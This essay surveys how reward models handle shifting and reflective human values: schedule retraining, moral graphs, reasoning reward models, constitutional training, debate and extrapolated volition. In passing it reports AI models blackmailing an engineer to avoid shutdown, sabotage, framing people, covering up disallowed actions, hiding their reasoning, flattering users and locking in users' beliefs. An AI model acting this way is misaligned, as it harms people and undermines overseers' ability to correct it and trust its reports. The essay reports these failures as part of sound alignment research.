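A change in human values after training would be fairly harmless if the AI had learned the right thing. In Astral Codex Ten's example of an AI that learned the wrong thing, the AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and it is unsure only which colour that is. It would ask people about colours, but their objections to paperclips would make no difference.

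Some defenders of the uncertain approach reply that an AI that has worked out what people value will do at least as well as the people correcting it. This holds only if the theories the AI considers include the true one. Suppose it considers only two theories: a person loves flattery and picks the flattering reply 90% of the time, or they don't care and pick it half the time. If the AI starts with even odds and the person picks the flattering reply 20 times in a row, the odds that they love flattery rise to about 127,000 to 1. The person then says "please stop flattering me". Even if that request is 100 times likelier from someone who doesn't love flattery, the odds that they love it are still about 1,300 to 1, so the AI goes on flattering them.

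A third theory could be that the person loves truth but has a weakness for flattery, as described earlier. Say this theory starts out a hundredth as probable as the theory that the person loves flattery. The 20 choices don't distinguish the two, so if the protest is again 100 times likelier under the new theory, they become equally probable. A wider class of theories therefore lets the AI take an objection seriously and gives it a reason to ask again.

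But some doubts can't be settled by asking. Someone embarrassed about loving flattery could make the same choices and the same protest, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that the AI might never be able to rule this out. Staying uncertain isn't enough to make the AI defer, because, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out, uncertainty matters only while there is still information to gain. If two theories predict the same veto, letting the person use it doesn't help the AI learn which theory is true.

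Changing values can help by continually raising new questions that a person can answer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone turns against an action they once approved, so that it is worth −20 to them instead of 10. After six months, the chance that they still approve is about 74%. Acting without asking is then worth about 2, while asking first and acting only if they still approve is worth about 7. An AI that allowed for change would therefore keep checking, even if it was once sure. It would have to treat older judgments as weaker evidence, which a reward model fitted to one pool of comparisons doesn't do. Checking also works only if the AI hasn't shaped the answer, since someone it had converted to conspiracy theories would approve more of them every month.

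Another reply is to build AI that accepts correction even when it is sure it is right, a property researchers call *corrigibility*. It appeals to people who doubt that anyone can write down a wide enough class of theories, because it should still work when the AI has learned the wrong values. But no one has a robust way to guarantee it. An AI that expects a correction to lower its score has a reason to look for a way around the requirement to accept it. The requirement also has to specify whose correction counts. Alice told her assistant to refuse her later requests, so obeying her today means disobeying her earlier instruction. Always following the latest instruction would protect her from an overconfident assistant, but not from one that had already changed what she asks for.

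### Retraining on a schedule

Developers usually deal with changing values by collecting fresh judgments from time to time and retraining the reward model, which is also the most direct remedy for overoptimisation. This is a good approach for new facts and revised values. Most people's values don't change much in a year, and a reward model retrained annually is on average only six months out of date. Retraining needs no theory of moral progress, and in *ProgressGym* simple retraining was often about as good as trying to predict future values.

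Developers who retrain a reward model have to decide what to do with the old data. Suppose raters preferred reply A to reply B in 70% of 100,000 old comparisons, but in only 30% of 20,000 new ones. In the combined data, A is preferred 63% of the time, so the retrained model would rank it first even though most people now prefer B. Dropping the old data fixes this but also discards any careful judgments that people still hold. Asking some of the original raters again would show which judgments to keep.

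Retraining works much less well when the AI itself has changed people. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose values the system has locked in may express those same values again. New data from Bob, for example, would strengthen the reward model's prediction that he wants conspiracy theories. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, learning from users is one half of the feedback loop, and stronger learning makes lock-in more likely. If the updates did cause the downturns in their ChatGPT data, retraining would be part of the cause.

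Developers could at least find out how much of the change they caused. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, and note that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run them. For example, a company could randomly give some volunteers a version that doesn't adapt to their approval, and ask both groups the same questions a year later. If both groups had changed their minds in the same way, the adaptive system probably wouldn't be the cause, and the company could retrain on the new answers with more confidence. If only the users of the adaptive version had changed, the company would need to ask them why before treating their new answers as an improvement. The comparison would miss any effect that both versions have, and it will get harder to find volunteers whose values no AI has influenced.

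## Methods that put reflection into the training signal

Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons keeps its data current but doesn't make the data more reflective if raters still spend only a few seconds on each choice. Several research groups have tried to build reflection into the data or the scoring model. Their methods differ in who reflects, when, what record they leave, and whether anyone can contest the result later.

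| Method | Who reflects | When | What remains | How people could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided dialogue | the user | before the system scores anything | the conversation | reread it and correct it |
| Moral graph | a sample of the public | before training | a map of values and votes | trace a value to its votes, and vote again |
| Reasoning reward model | the model | every time it scores | a written analysis | dispute the analysis, if it gives the real reasons |
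| Written constitution | its authors, then an AI model | while writing it, then while producing training data | the text and the training examples | ask the authors to revise it |
| Amplification and debate | a person with AI help | before giving each judgment | the arguments and the verdict | reopen the arguments |

### A conversation before the score

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that discusses a person's own standard with them before applying it. In their larger study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple computer game. Four agents, each with its own orchard, share a grid of apples and rubbish, and the participant judges whether the blue agent treats the others with respect. The method has five steps.

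1. The system sorts recorded games into groups and shows the person a typical game from each. The person says whether the blue agent was respectful, and why.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5 in these studies) guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person explains which of these features matter to them. If their view has changed, they go back and judge the games again.
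4. The system finds the game it is least sure about and asks the person to judge and explain that one too.
5. The language model then reads the whole conversation and classifies new games as respectful or disrespectful.

The system measures its uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gives the two labels. A game with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 55% and 45% scores 0.9, so it is much more worth asking about.

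In a second study, nine people taught the system how a self-driving car should choose between harming different people or animals. After the dialogue, participants in both studies labelled 50 new cases, and the researchers tested each method on 20 of them. The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which weights the two labels equally, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
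|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with examples and explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the language model's accuracy in both studies, although the result for cars is borderline (p = 0.05). It helped most where people disagreed. One participant judged respect only by whether agents stayed in their own part of the grid, while three others each used seven different features. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the cars, and the small network beat the dialogue there by 14 points. It also took less of participants' time, since 30 labels take about seven minutes at the speed they worked and the average conversation took more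 than 18. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so a current model would probably make better use of the same conversation.

This is closer to a test of considered judgment than most studies of reward models, because participants talked through their standard before giving labels. In interviews, some said that their idea of respect had changed, and the system's suggestions had led five of the 21 to reconsider. But they labelled the games straight after the conversation and spent about 16 seconds on each, roughly the time Evans and colleagues allowed for a *fast* answer. If participants had merely picked up ideas from the system without reflecting on them, those ideas would have affected the labels, and a model given the conversation would have predicted the labels better. Labels from a second group who had no dialogue, and new labels from everyone a week later, would help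 separate reflection from suggestion.

The conversation is a good record because it contains the person's reasons in their own words, and they can correct it later. It is less practical as a training signal. Blair and colleagues warn that querying a language model for every score can become prohibitively expensive, and suggest having it write a scoring program instead, which would be cheaper but less flexible.

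### Choosing the wiser of two values

A conversation with one user can't settle how a public chatbot should treat everybody. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to combine the values of 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three hypothetical questions to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

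GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing, and that they see as part of living well rather than as a means to something else. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation might be one of your values, but whether it is open is not. When a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, or ask about a time when they had lived by it. The answers went onto a *values card*. One consideration on a card for the abortion question was whether the reply could help the girl find people with more life experience. In all, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

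The researchers next studied which values people consider *wiser*. They defined value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If most readers of a story said yes, the researchers linked the two values. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

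The result is a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the wisest value for each context. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score. A value can therefore rise even if few people thought of it themselves. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants voted, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This example is encouraging, but the value came from only about 13 of the 60 conversations with these women.

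About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others had voted less wise and one that others had voted wiser, and 89% thought its position was fair. Around 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. But participants gave these answers just after a process that typically took 15 minutes, so the answers are themselves a form of immediate approval.

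The stories are a bigger weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so a reader who agreed may only have found the story convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a good story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing a second set of stories in which the same person moves in the opposite direction, and showing each set to half the participants. If most readers in both halves said the person had become wiser, their votes would reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

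The researchers are also pleased that the graph contains only one small cycle, a loop of values that no ranking can fit. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the links cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values, which left few chances for a cycle to appear. Participants also chose cards written for a different question as often as cards written for their own (38% of the time in both cases). This may mean that the values carry over well to new situations, or that the cards are so general that they suit almost any question.

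Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph in this study. They suggest finding the wisest value for the user's situation and having people or a language model rate how well each reply follows it. That last step is another learned or automated score, which a system could learn to exploit. But the graph restricts each value to a certain context, which should make it harder for a system to push one value too far everywhere. People could also trace a reply they dislike to a particular value and the votes behind it, which they can't do with thousands of pooled comparisons.

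Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the moral graph a larger role in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They argue that aligning an AI system with its operator is not enough if the operator's own goals are bad for people. For instance, a person's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" at a social media company, then advertising figures, then quarterly revenue. At each level, someone optimises a number that reflects less of what the person wanted. They propose aligning AI systems and institutions together, using *thick models of value*, which include reasons and distinguish a value from a habit, a fad or an addiction. The moral graph is one of their main examples.

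For reward models, the useful part of this proposal is its account of what makes a change in values an improvement. A new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or it might explain how two conflicting values fit together. For example, respect for the person you are talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. A preference ranking shows only that something has changed. This standard might have helped with Bob, the man an AI turned into a conspiracy theorist, if he was glad of the change but couldn't name anything he had previously overlooked. He probably would name something, though, and people who don't share his beliefs would have to decide whether he was right. Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

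### Reward models that reason before they score

Many newer reward models write an analysis before they give a verdict, and their developers often call this reflection. Generating an analysis is much cheaper than interviewing people, and the model can do it for every output.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a reward model that reflects only when it is unsure. It first names the better of two replies, A or B, in a single word. Its confidence is the size of

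log(P(A) / P(B))

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities it gives to the two answers. If the confidence is at least 5, which means odds of about 148 to 1, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the model compares the replies in writing and gives a final verdict. In training, it gets +1 if the final verdict matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't. Each training example appears twice, with A forced as the first verdict in one copy and B in the other, so that the model learns to change a wrong first answer instead of defending it.

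Having the model reflect every time raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. The gain was only about 2 points on RewardBench, a general test of agreement with human preferences, but about 9 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell substance from style, and 6 on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers in subjects like coding. Having the model reflect only when unsure achieved most of the average gain, reaching 81.1% with less computation.

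*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to judge analyses as well as replies. The model writes several analyses of the same pair of replies. If one analysis leads to the labelled answer and another doesn't, the model learns to prefer the one that does. To score new replies, it writes eight analyses, picks the one it generated with the most confidence, and compares the other seven with it. The analyses that beat it vote on the verdict.

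This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 72.7% to 76.4%. It also made the verdict depend much less on which reply came first, a real improvement given how much order affected the moral rankings in Wasson and colleagues' study. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points on average, but only about 1 point on the benchmark drawn from ordinary users' choices.

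Neither result shows that a reward model agrees with considered judgment, because both teams trained and tested their models on existing labels. In the example of the customer who needs an 8K screen, most quick raters preferred the false reply, so the label favours it. Under CAMEL's rule, an analysis that checks the specifications and rejects that reply gets −1, while one that praises its friendly tone gets +1. ReflectRM would learn that the second analysis was the better reasoning. Qin and colleagues say that comparing analyses reduces the risk of rewarding after-the-fact rationalisations, but if the label is wrong, the comparison rewards the rationalisation.

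A benchmark score alone doesn't show how closely a reward model matches people's considered judgments. Suppose a model matches the labels 83% of the time, and the labels match considered judgment 75% of the time (an invented figure). Because there are only two possible answers, the model is right whenever it departs from a mistaken label. If all of its departures correct mistakes, it agrees with considered judgment 92% of the time. If none do, it agrees only 58% of the time. Its benchmark score is 83% in both cases. A model that matched every label would agree with considered judgment 75% of the time, so a model with a higher score could be a worse substitute.

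The objection is to the labels, not the reasoning. Where a label records a checkable fact, as in JudgeBench, reasoning that matches it more often is better. Developers could also train CAMEL or ReflectRM on considered judgments without changing the method. CAMEL's confidence measure might help them decide which cases to send to people, though it would miss the mistakes that most raters share. A model trained on those raters' choices would predict with high confidence that the customer prefers the false reply, so the case wouldn't trigger reflection. Reward models that reason also tend to lose their advantage when a system is optimised against them.

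### Turning a constitution into training data

People can put their reflection into a written constitution before training begins. In Anthropic's original 2022 method, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles from the constitution. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and a reward model learns from those choices. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is far longer than the original list of principles, and much of it explains the reasons for its guidance.

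Edelman and colleagues object that a text like this leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts. A longer text that gives reasons should narrow the options, but a model still has to learn to apply those reasons to situations the text doesn't cover.

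In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works. In an earlier experiment, AI models working at a fictional company had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted training that would stop such behaviour without simply teaching the model to pass this test. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

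| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

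The last row is the most interesting because its training data look so different from the test. In each example, a user faces an ethical problem, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The researchers split the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each one, improve it and draft a reply. Claude then reread the exchange beside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit the section better. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

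Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits. Training on the advice data gave better results in those audits too. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

In a minor result, they found that selecting training examples with the preference model from Claude's ordinary RLHF training worked worse than having a language model check whether the AI had behaved well. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in this setting. At the time, most of the training data on good behaviour came from ordinary chats, where the AI had no tools it could use to blackmail anyone. The result is consistent with the general difficulty of applying a learned reward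 model to new kinds of cases.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training a model on the reasons for good behaviour can work better than training it on the behaviour alone. The evidence is good for this kind of failure, but the rewriting step probably improved the replies in several ways at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Hardly anyone needs to reflect to see that blackmail is wrong. The tests therefore show that good conduct can spread from one setting to another when everyone agrees on what it is, but not what a model would learn about questions on which careful people change their minds, such as whether to give a comforting or a blunt answer.

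It is also hard to predict how far such training will carry over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, says the team's work is increasingly needed to anticipate how training will shape the models' alignment. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Good results on a few tests clearly don't guarantee good conduct everywhere, though these incidents don't show which part of the training failed.

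Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer more encouraging evidence. They had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. No comparable benchmark exists for considered judgment, and without one, developers could easily mistake a narrow change for a general one.

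The written reasons may also become a less reliable record of how a model decides. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore give reasons that fit the constitution perfectly but reach its decision in some other way. To address this, his team inspects the model's internal activity, which may eventually let people check the stated reasons against the real ones.

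### Is constitutional training a kind of reflective equilibrium?

Brophy argues that constitutional methods resemble wide reflective equilibrium, because developers start with messy judgments, filter out the unreliable ones, propose principles and test them on difficult cases. He thinks that if developers followed the philosophical method properly, the resulting behaviour would have some moral justification beyond having passed a test.

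His complaint that the principles never change in response to the answers does apply to the recipe for the advice data. Suppose a section tells Claude to respect users' choices, and Claude therefore drafts a personal message for someone without asking any questions. Careful readers might decide that Claude should have first asked what the user wanted to say. Reflective equilibrium would allow that judgment to change the principle, but the recipe does not.

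Anthropic's staff can read about cases like this and revise the text between training runs, but then the staff do the reflecting and the model learns only the result. Brophy compares a fixed constitution with the American one, which the Supreme Court can reinterpret without an amendment. A model has some of the same freedom when it applies a principle. But a court publishes its interpretation and later courts can overrule it, whereas a model's interpretation is spread across millions of replies and may change without anyone noticing.

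The philosopher Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of the method after Rawls, held that background theories need support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they test. Otherwise, a person could make a set of prejudices fit together and mistake the fit for evidence. This further requirement is harder to meet because Claude wrote the dilemmas for the advice data, drafted the replies and corrected them. If Claude misreads a section of the constitution, it will probably do so at every step, and the finished data will look consistent. Independent support would have to come from people or research that played no part in producing the data.

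It is also unclear how well the model's own views fit together after this training. Kutasov and colleagues asked trained models about the same topics in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. A person whose answers differed in this way would not be in reflective equilibrium. The researchers take the difference to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it is learning to play.

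Developers could test how closely this process resembles reflective equilibrium by listing cases in which careful readers reject what the constitution recommends, and recording what they changed in response. The process would come fairly close, at least for the people making the changes, if they sometimes revised the constitution and explained why. If they only ever corrected the model, it would not be reflective equilibrium, however often they repeated it. Even if the constitution and their judgments became coherent, that would not establish whether they could legitimately decide for everyone else.

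### Helping people to judge

People could also keep making the judgments themselves, with help from AI. In *amplification*, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has AI assistants answer those, and combines the answers into a better judgment than they could reach alone. Developers then train a model to give that judgment directly and use it as the assistant for harder questions, repeating the process. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. A reward model can learn from the judgments made in either method, as it does from ordinary comparisons. The 2018 study of fast and slow judgments was an early attempt to find out whether a model could copy the slow ones.

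Experiments on debate have mostly used reading comprehension, because researchers can check the answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), human judges chose answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two human experts argue for opposite answers, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help.

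These gains are large. In Wen and colleagues' work, by contrast, a single model learned to make wrong answers about stories more convincing. An opponent who has read the story can point out an invented quotation that an evaluator with three minutes might miss.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges. Debate gave better results than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information. This matters for considered judgment because many questions of value are like the second case. Someone deciding whether they would rather hear a comforting answer about their illness or an accurate one may already have all the relevant facts.

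Even so, a debater could point out a consideration they had overlooked, as the suggestions in Blair and colleagues' dialogue did for some participants. It is hard to tell whether this has improved their judgment or only changed it. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could one day add new values to a moral graph and that people could check whether each is wiser than the last. They are encouraged that participants accepted other people's votes about which values were wiser than their own. But a story by GPT-4 might have swayed those participants, and a superintelligence could probably write one that would sway almost anyone.

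Mistakes can also build up in amplification, because each round trains on the judgments of the round before. If each round made 2% of the still-correct judgments wrong, and no later round corrected any errors, about 18% would be wrong after ten rounds. On factual questions, developers can limit this by occasionally checking judgments against known answers. Chen and colleagues chose failures that can be checked against objective benchmarks, partly because flawed human judgment can miss errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

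Judgments about values can't be checked against known correct answers, but developers could look for signs of manipulation. They could repeat a debate with the two AI systems switching sides, to see whether people were following the argument or the better debater. They could also ask people again a month later, after someone who had no part in the debate had given them the best objections to their verdict. A verdict that stayed the same through both checks might still be mistaken, but it would be a much better label for a reward model than a choice somebody made in 16 seconds.

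## Whether a perfect prediction of reflection would be enough

Suppose developers had a reward model that correctly predicted what people would conclude after reflection in every case, and that stayed accurate however hard a system trained against it. The developers would still have had to choose whose reflection it predicts, under what conditions and for how long, and different choices might have led to different conclusions. People would also have to decide whether to accept a conclusion they hadn't yet reached themselves.

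### Ideal advisers

Philosophers came to the problem of defining reflection by asking what is good for a person. What a person wants isn't always good for them. In a LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who writes as crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Asking what the person would want with full information rules out drinking the bleach, but it can also rule out sensible actions. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know and have no wish to look. Ideal-adviser theories therefore ask what the informed version would want the *actual* person to do.

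Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Michael Smith applied a similar test to reasons for action. On Smith's account, people who deliberate remove false beliefs and also try to make their desires justifiable as a set, which can create new desires and destroy old ones.

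Smith expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires about what to do in any given situation. Railton's account doesn't need this, since what is good for one person may not be good for another. A perfect reward model would have a single set of desires to predict if Smith is right, and at least one set per person if he is not.

### Extrapolated volition and indirect normativity

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used the same idea to settle what a superintelligence should aim at. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew better. He proposed that an AI should work out the volition of humanity, roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were"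 and had grown up further together.

Knowing more is enough to get Fred his diamond. The condition about being the people we wish we were is for harder cases, such as one where Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The condition about growing up together is included because people's values depend on the arguments they hear and the company they keep, and we wouldn't trust the values of someone who had matured alone in a padded cell.

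The AI would act on volitions that *cohere*. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so this isn't a majority vote. The result would be only a starting point, because the AI would ask the extrapolated people what they wanted it to run next, and they might replace the whole method. Yudkowsky changed his mind about the coherence rules within two days of writing them and moved them out of the core proposal.

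Muehlhauser and crazy88 distinguish coherent extrapolated volition from ideal-adviser theories, which define what is good and so have to give a plausible answer in every case. Coherent extrapolated volition is a way of finding out what is good, so it can occasionally be wrong and still be useful. A reward model is also a way of finding out what is good, so an objection that would refute a definition may only slightly weaken the case for using the model.

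Paul Christiano tried to make the target precise enough to write down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an article by Christiano, gives the basic form. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

This is *indirect normativity*, in which developers define a process that determines the values and leave the AI to work out the result. A perfect reward model for idealised judgment would be U. An AI that doesn't know U can still use it by averaging over what U might be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that I would conclude that fish matter little and rate a plan for a fish farm at 5, and a 40% chance that I would conclude that they matter a lot and rate it at −50 (invented numbers). The expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 50 = −17, so the AI should not carry out the plan, even though I would probably approve of it.

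Christiano also suggested asking how good a person would judge each *action* to be, because a whole world is a huge thing to evaluate. The reflection then only needs to be as wise as the AI, because an AI that can't foresee a consequence can't act on the fact that the person would have liked it.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) specifies the process of reflection itself. Developers would record someone's brain in detail and define a mathematical model that fits the recording. They would then define a simulated environment in which the modeled person has unlimited computing power and as much time as they like. The person outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. Christiano considered this the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but not an adequate solution to controlling AI.

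Nobody would have to run the simulation, because the AI could reason about what the person would probably output. It should be able to infer, for example, that they wouldn't approve of torture. A commenter on *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, questioned whether the definition alone would support even that inference. Developers could replace the brain recording with a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition would still pick out the same person, but the AI could learn nothing about them from it. The AI would have to watch and question real people, so a precise definition of idealised judgment doesn't remove the need for evidence about considered judgment.

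Other commenters worried that someone who spent years alone in a box deciding whether to cure a man of cancer might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that with unlimited computing power the person could build a pleasant place to work and create colleagues. But he accepted that the person's values might change in other ways. For instance, they would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and might start to care more about hypothetical people. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises the proposal for leaving the main task, deciding how to extrapolate values, to the simulated people. This is fair, but it is also true of coherent extrapolated volition, and leaving the task to those people may be sensible if they could do it better than developers in a hurry.

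### Two routes to different values

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 set out four of his objections. First, a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many idealised versions of them, and these may give conflicting advice. Second, some lives can perhaps be judged only by living them, and living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Third, to avoid that bias, an ideal adviser might have to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a monk's life after living a gambler's is not much like being a monk, and the procedure might drive the adviser insane. Fourth, an adviser used to perfection might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better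 off dead.

They think a "parliament" could avoid all of these except the last. Many simulated versions of the person, each developed along a different path, would vote and trade, replacing the single adviser who has lived every life. But somebody would have to choose the members, and if most paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mad majority. The result would also depend on the voting rule, as it did when a head-to-head majority chose reply A and a Borda count chose reply B.

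Different paths of reflection can lead to different conclusions even without madness or amnesia. Suppose Nadia has a serious illness and is deciding how frankly she wants an AI assistant to discuss her chances. Let x be the weight she gives to frankness, from 0 (only comfort matters) to 1 (only frankness matters). She starts at 0.5 and plans to visit two friends who have had the same illness. Amir heard the truth early and is glad, because he used the time to travel with his children. Beth also heard it early and has been too frightened to enjoy anything since. The first visit moves Nadia halfway towards that friend's view. By the second visit she has an opinion of her own, so she moves only a quarter of the way towards the other friend's view.

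| Order of visits | x after the first visit | x after the second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Amir, then Beth | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Beth, then Amir | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Nadia hears the same facts from the same people in either order, but her final view depends on whom she sees first, and that depends on who is free on Tuesday. If she sees Amir first, she ends up wanting frankness and takes Beth's story as a reason for doctors to break bad news gently. If she sees Beth first, she ends up wanting comfort and thinks Amir is unusually brave. Each version of Nadia can explain her view and account for the story that seems to conflict with it, so both have the fit between principles and cases that reflective equilibrium requires.

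Giving more weight to the first visit may be a bias that better reflection would correct, but if Nadia weighed her friends equally, she would end at exactly 0.5 and have no view. A reward model that averaged over the two orders would also give 0.5, which neither version of her believes. Yudkowsky calls this problem *spread* and distinguishes it from *muddle*, where a person contradicts themselves (they don't want a banana when they get one, and complain when they don't get one). Distributional preference learning could show the spread, but not which end was right.

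### Who counts as an improved self

Developers could try to remove the spread by specifying more exactly what counts as better reflection. Joe Carlsmith, who used to regard idealised values as his best guess about what value is, examines three possible sources for that specification and finds a problem with each.

Defining an improved self as one who knows everything relevant doesn't settle how that self should weigh simplicity against intuition, or loyalty against fairness. A mind that knew all the facts would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in complicated patterns. This being can't explain the appeal, and warns him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might see something precious that he can't, or it might have gone badly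 wrong as it grew.

Choosing the method of reflection according to the person's present wishes keeps the result closer to their own outlook. But people are as confused about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and some would choose a procedure that fixed their current beliefs before they had learned much. The procedure would also escape criticism, because the person would use it to judge everything else they think.

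Appealing to the wishes of an improved self is circular, because developers need to know which changes count as improvements before they can consult that self. Requiring the improved self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help much, since Bob was glad that an AI had made him a conspiracy theorist. And if every step needs checking, including the steps used for checking, there is no obvious place to stop. Suppose ten copies of a person must approve each step of reasoning, and each copy takes ten steps to decide. Checking one step then takes 100 steps, checking those takes 10,000, and checking those takes a million.

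### Where the routes agree

None of this shows that reflection could lead to just any conclusion. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible improved selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If nearly all of them reject something, he has good reason to avoid it, even if they disagree about much else.

Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable ways for Nadia to reflect. In 990 of them she rejects an assistant that lies about her test results, but she favours frankness in only 560 and comfort in the other 440. A reward model could then treat the rule against lying as settled, and the assistant could ask her about the tone. Yudkowsky would be much more willing to use distant and uncertain extrapolations to stop an AI from doing something than to make it do something. If there were an 80% chance that our far-off future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp,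 he would have the AI protect existing cheesecakes, but perhaps not fill people's lives with them.

A good procedure may also be enough, even if it could lead to more than one result. Two fair juries could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and people would accept either because of how the jury reached it. An AI could likewise follow one reasonable process of reflection and leave Nadia free to reopen the question.

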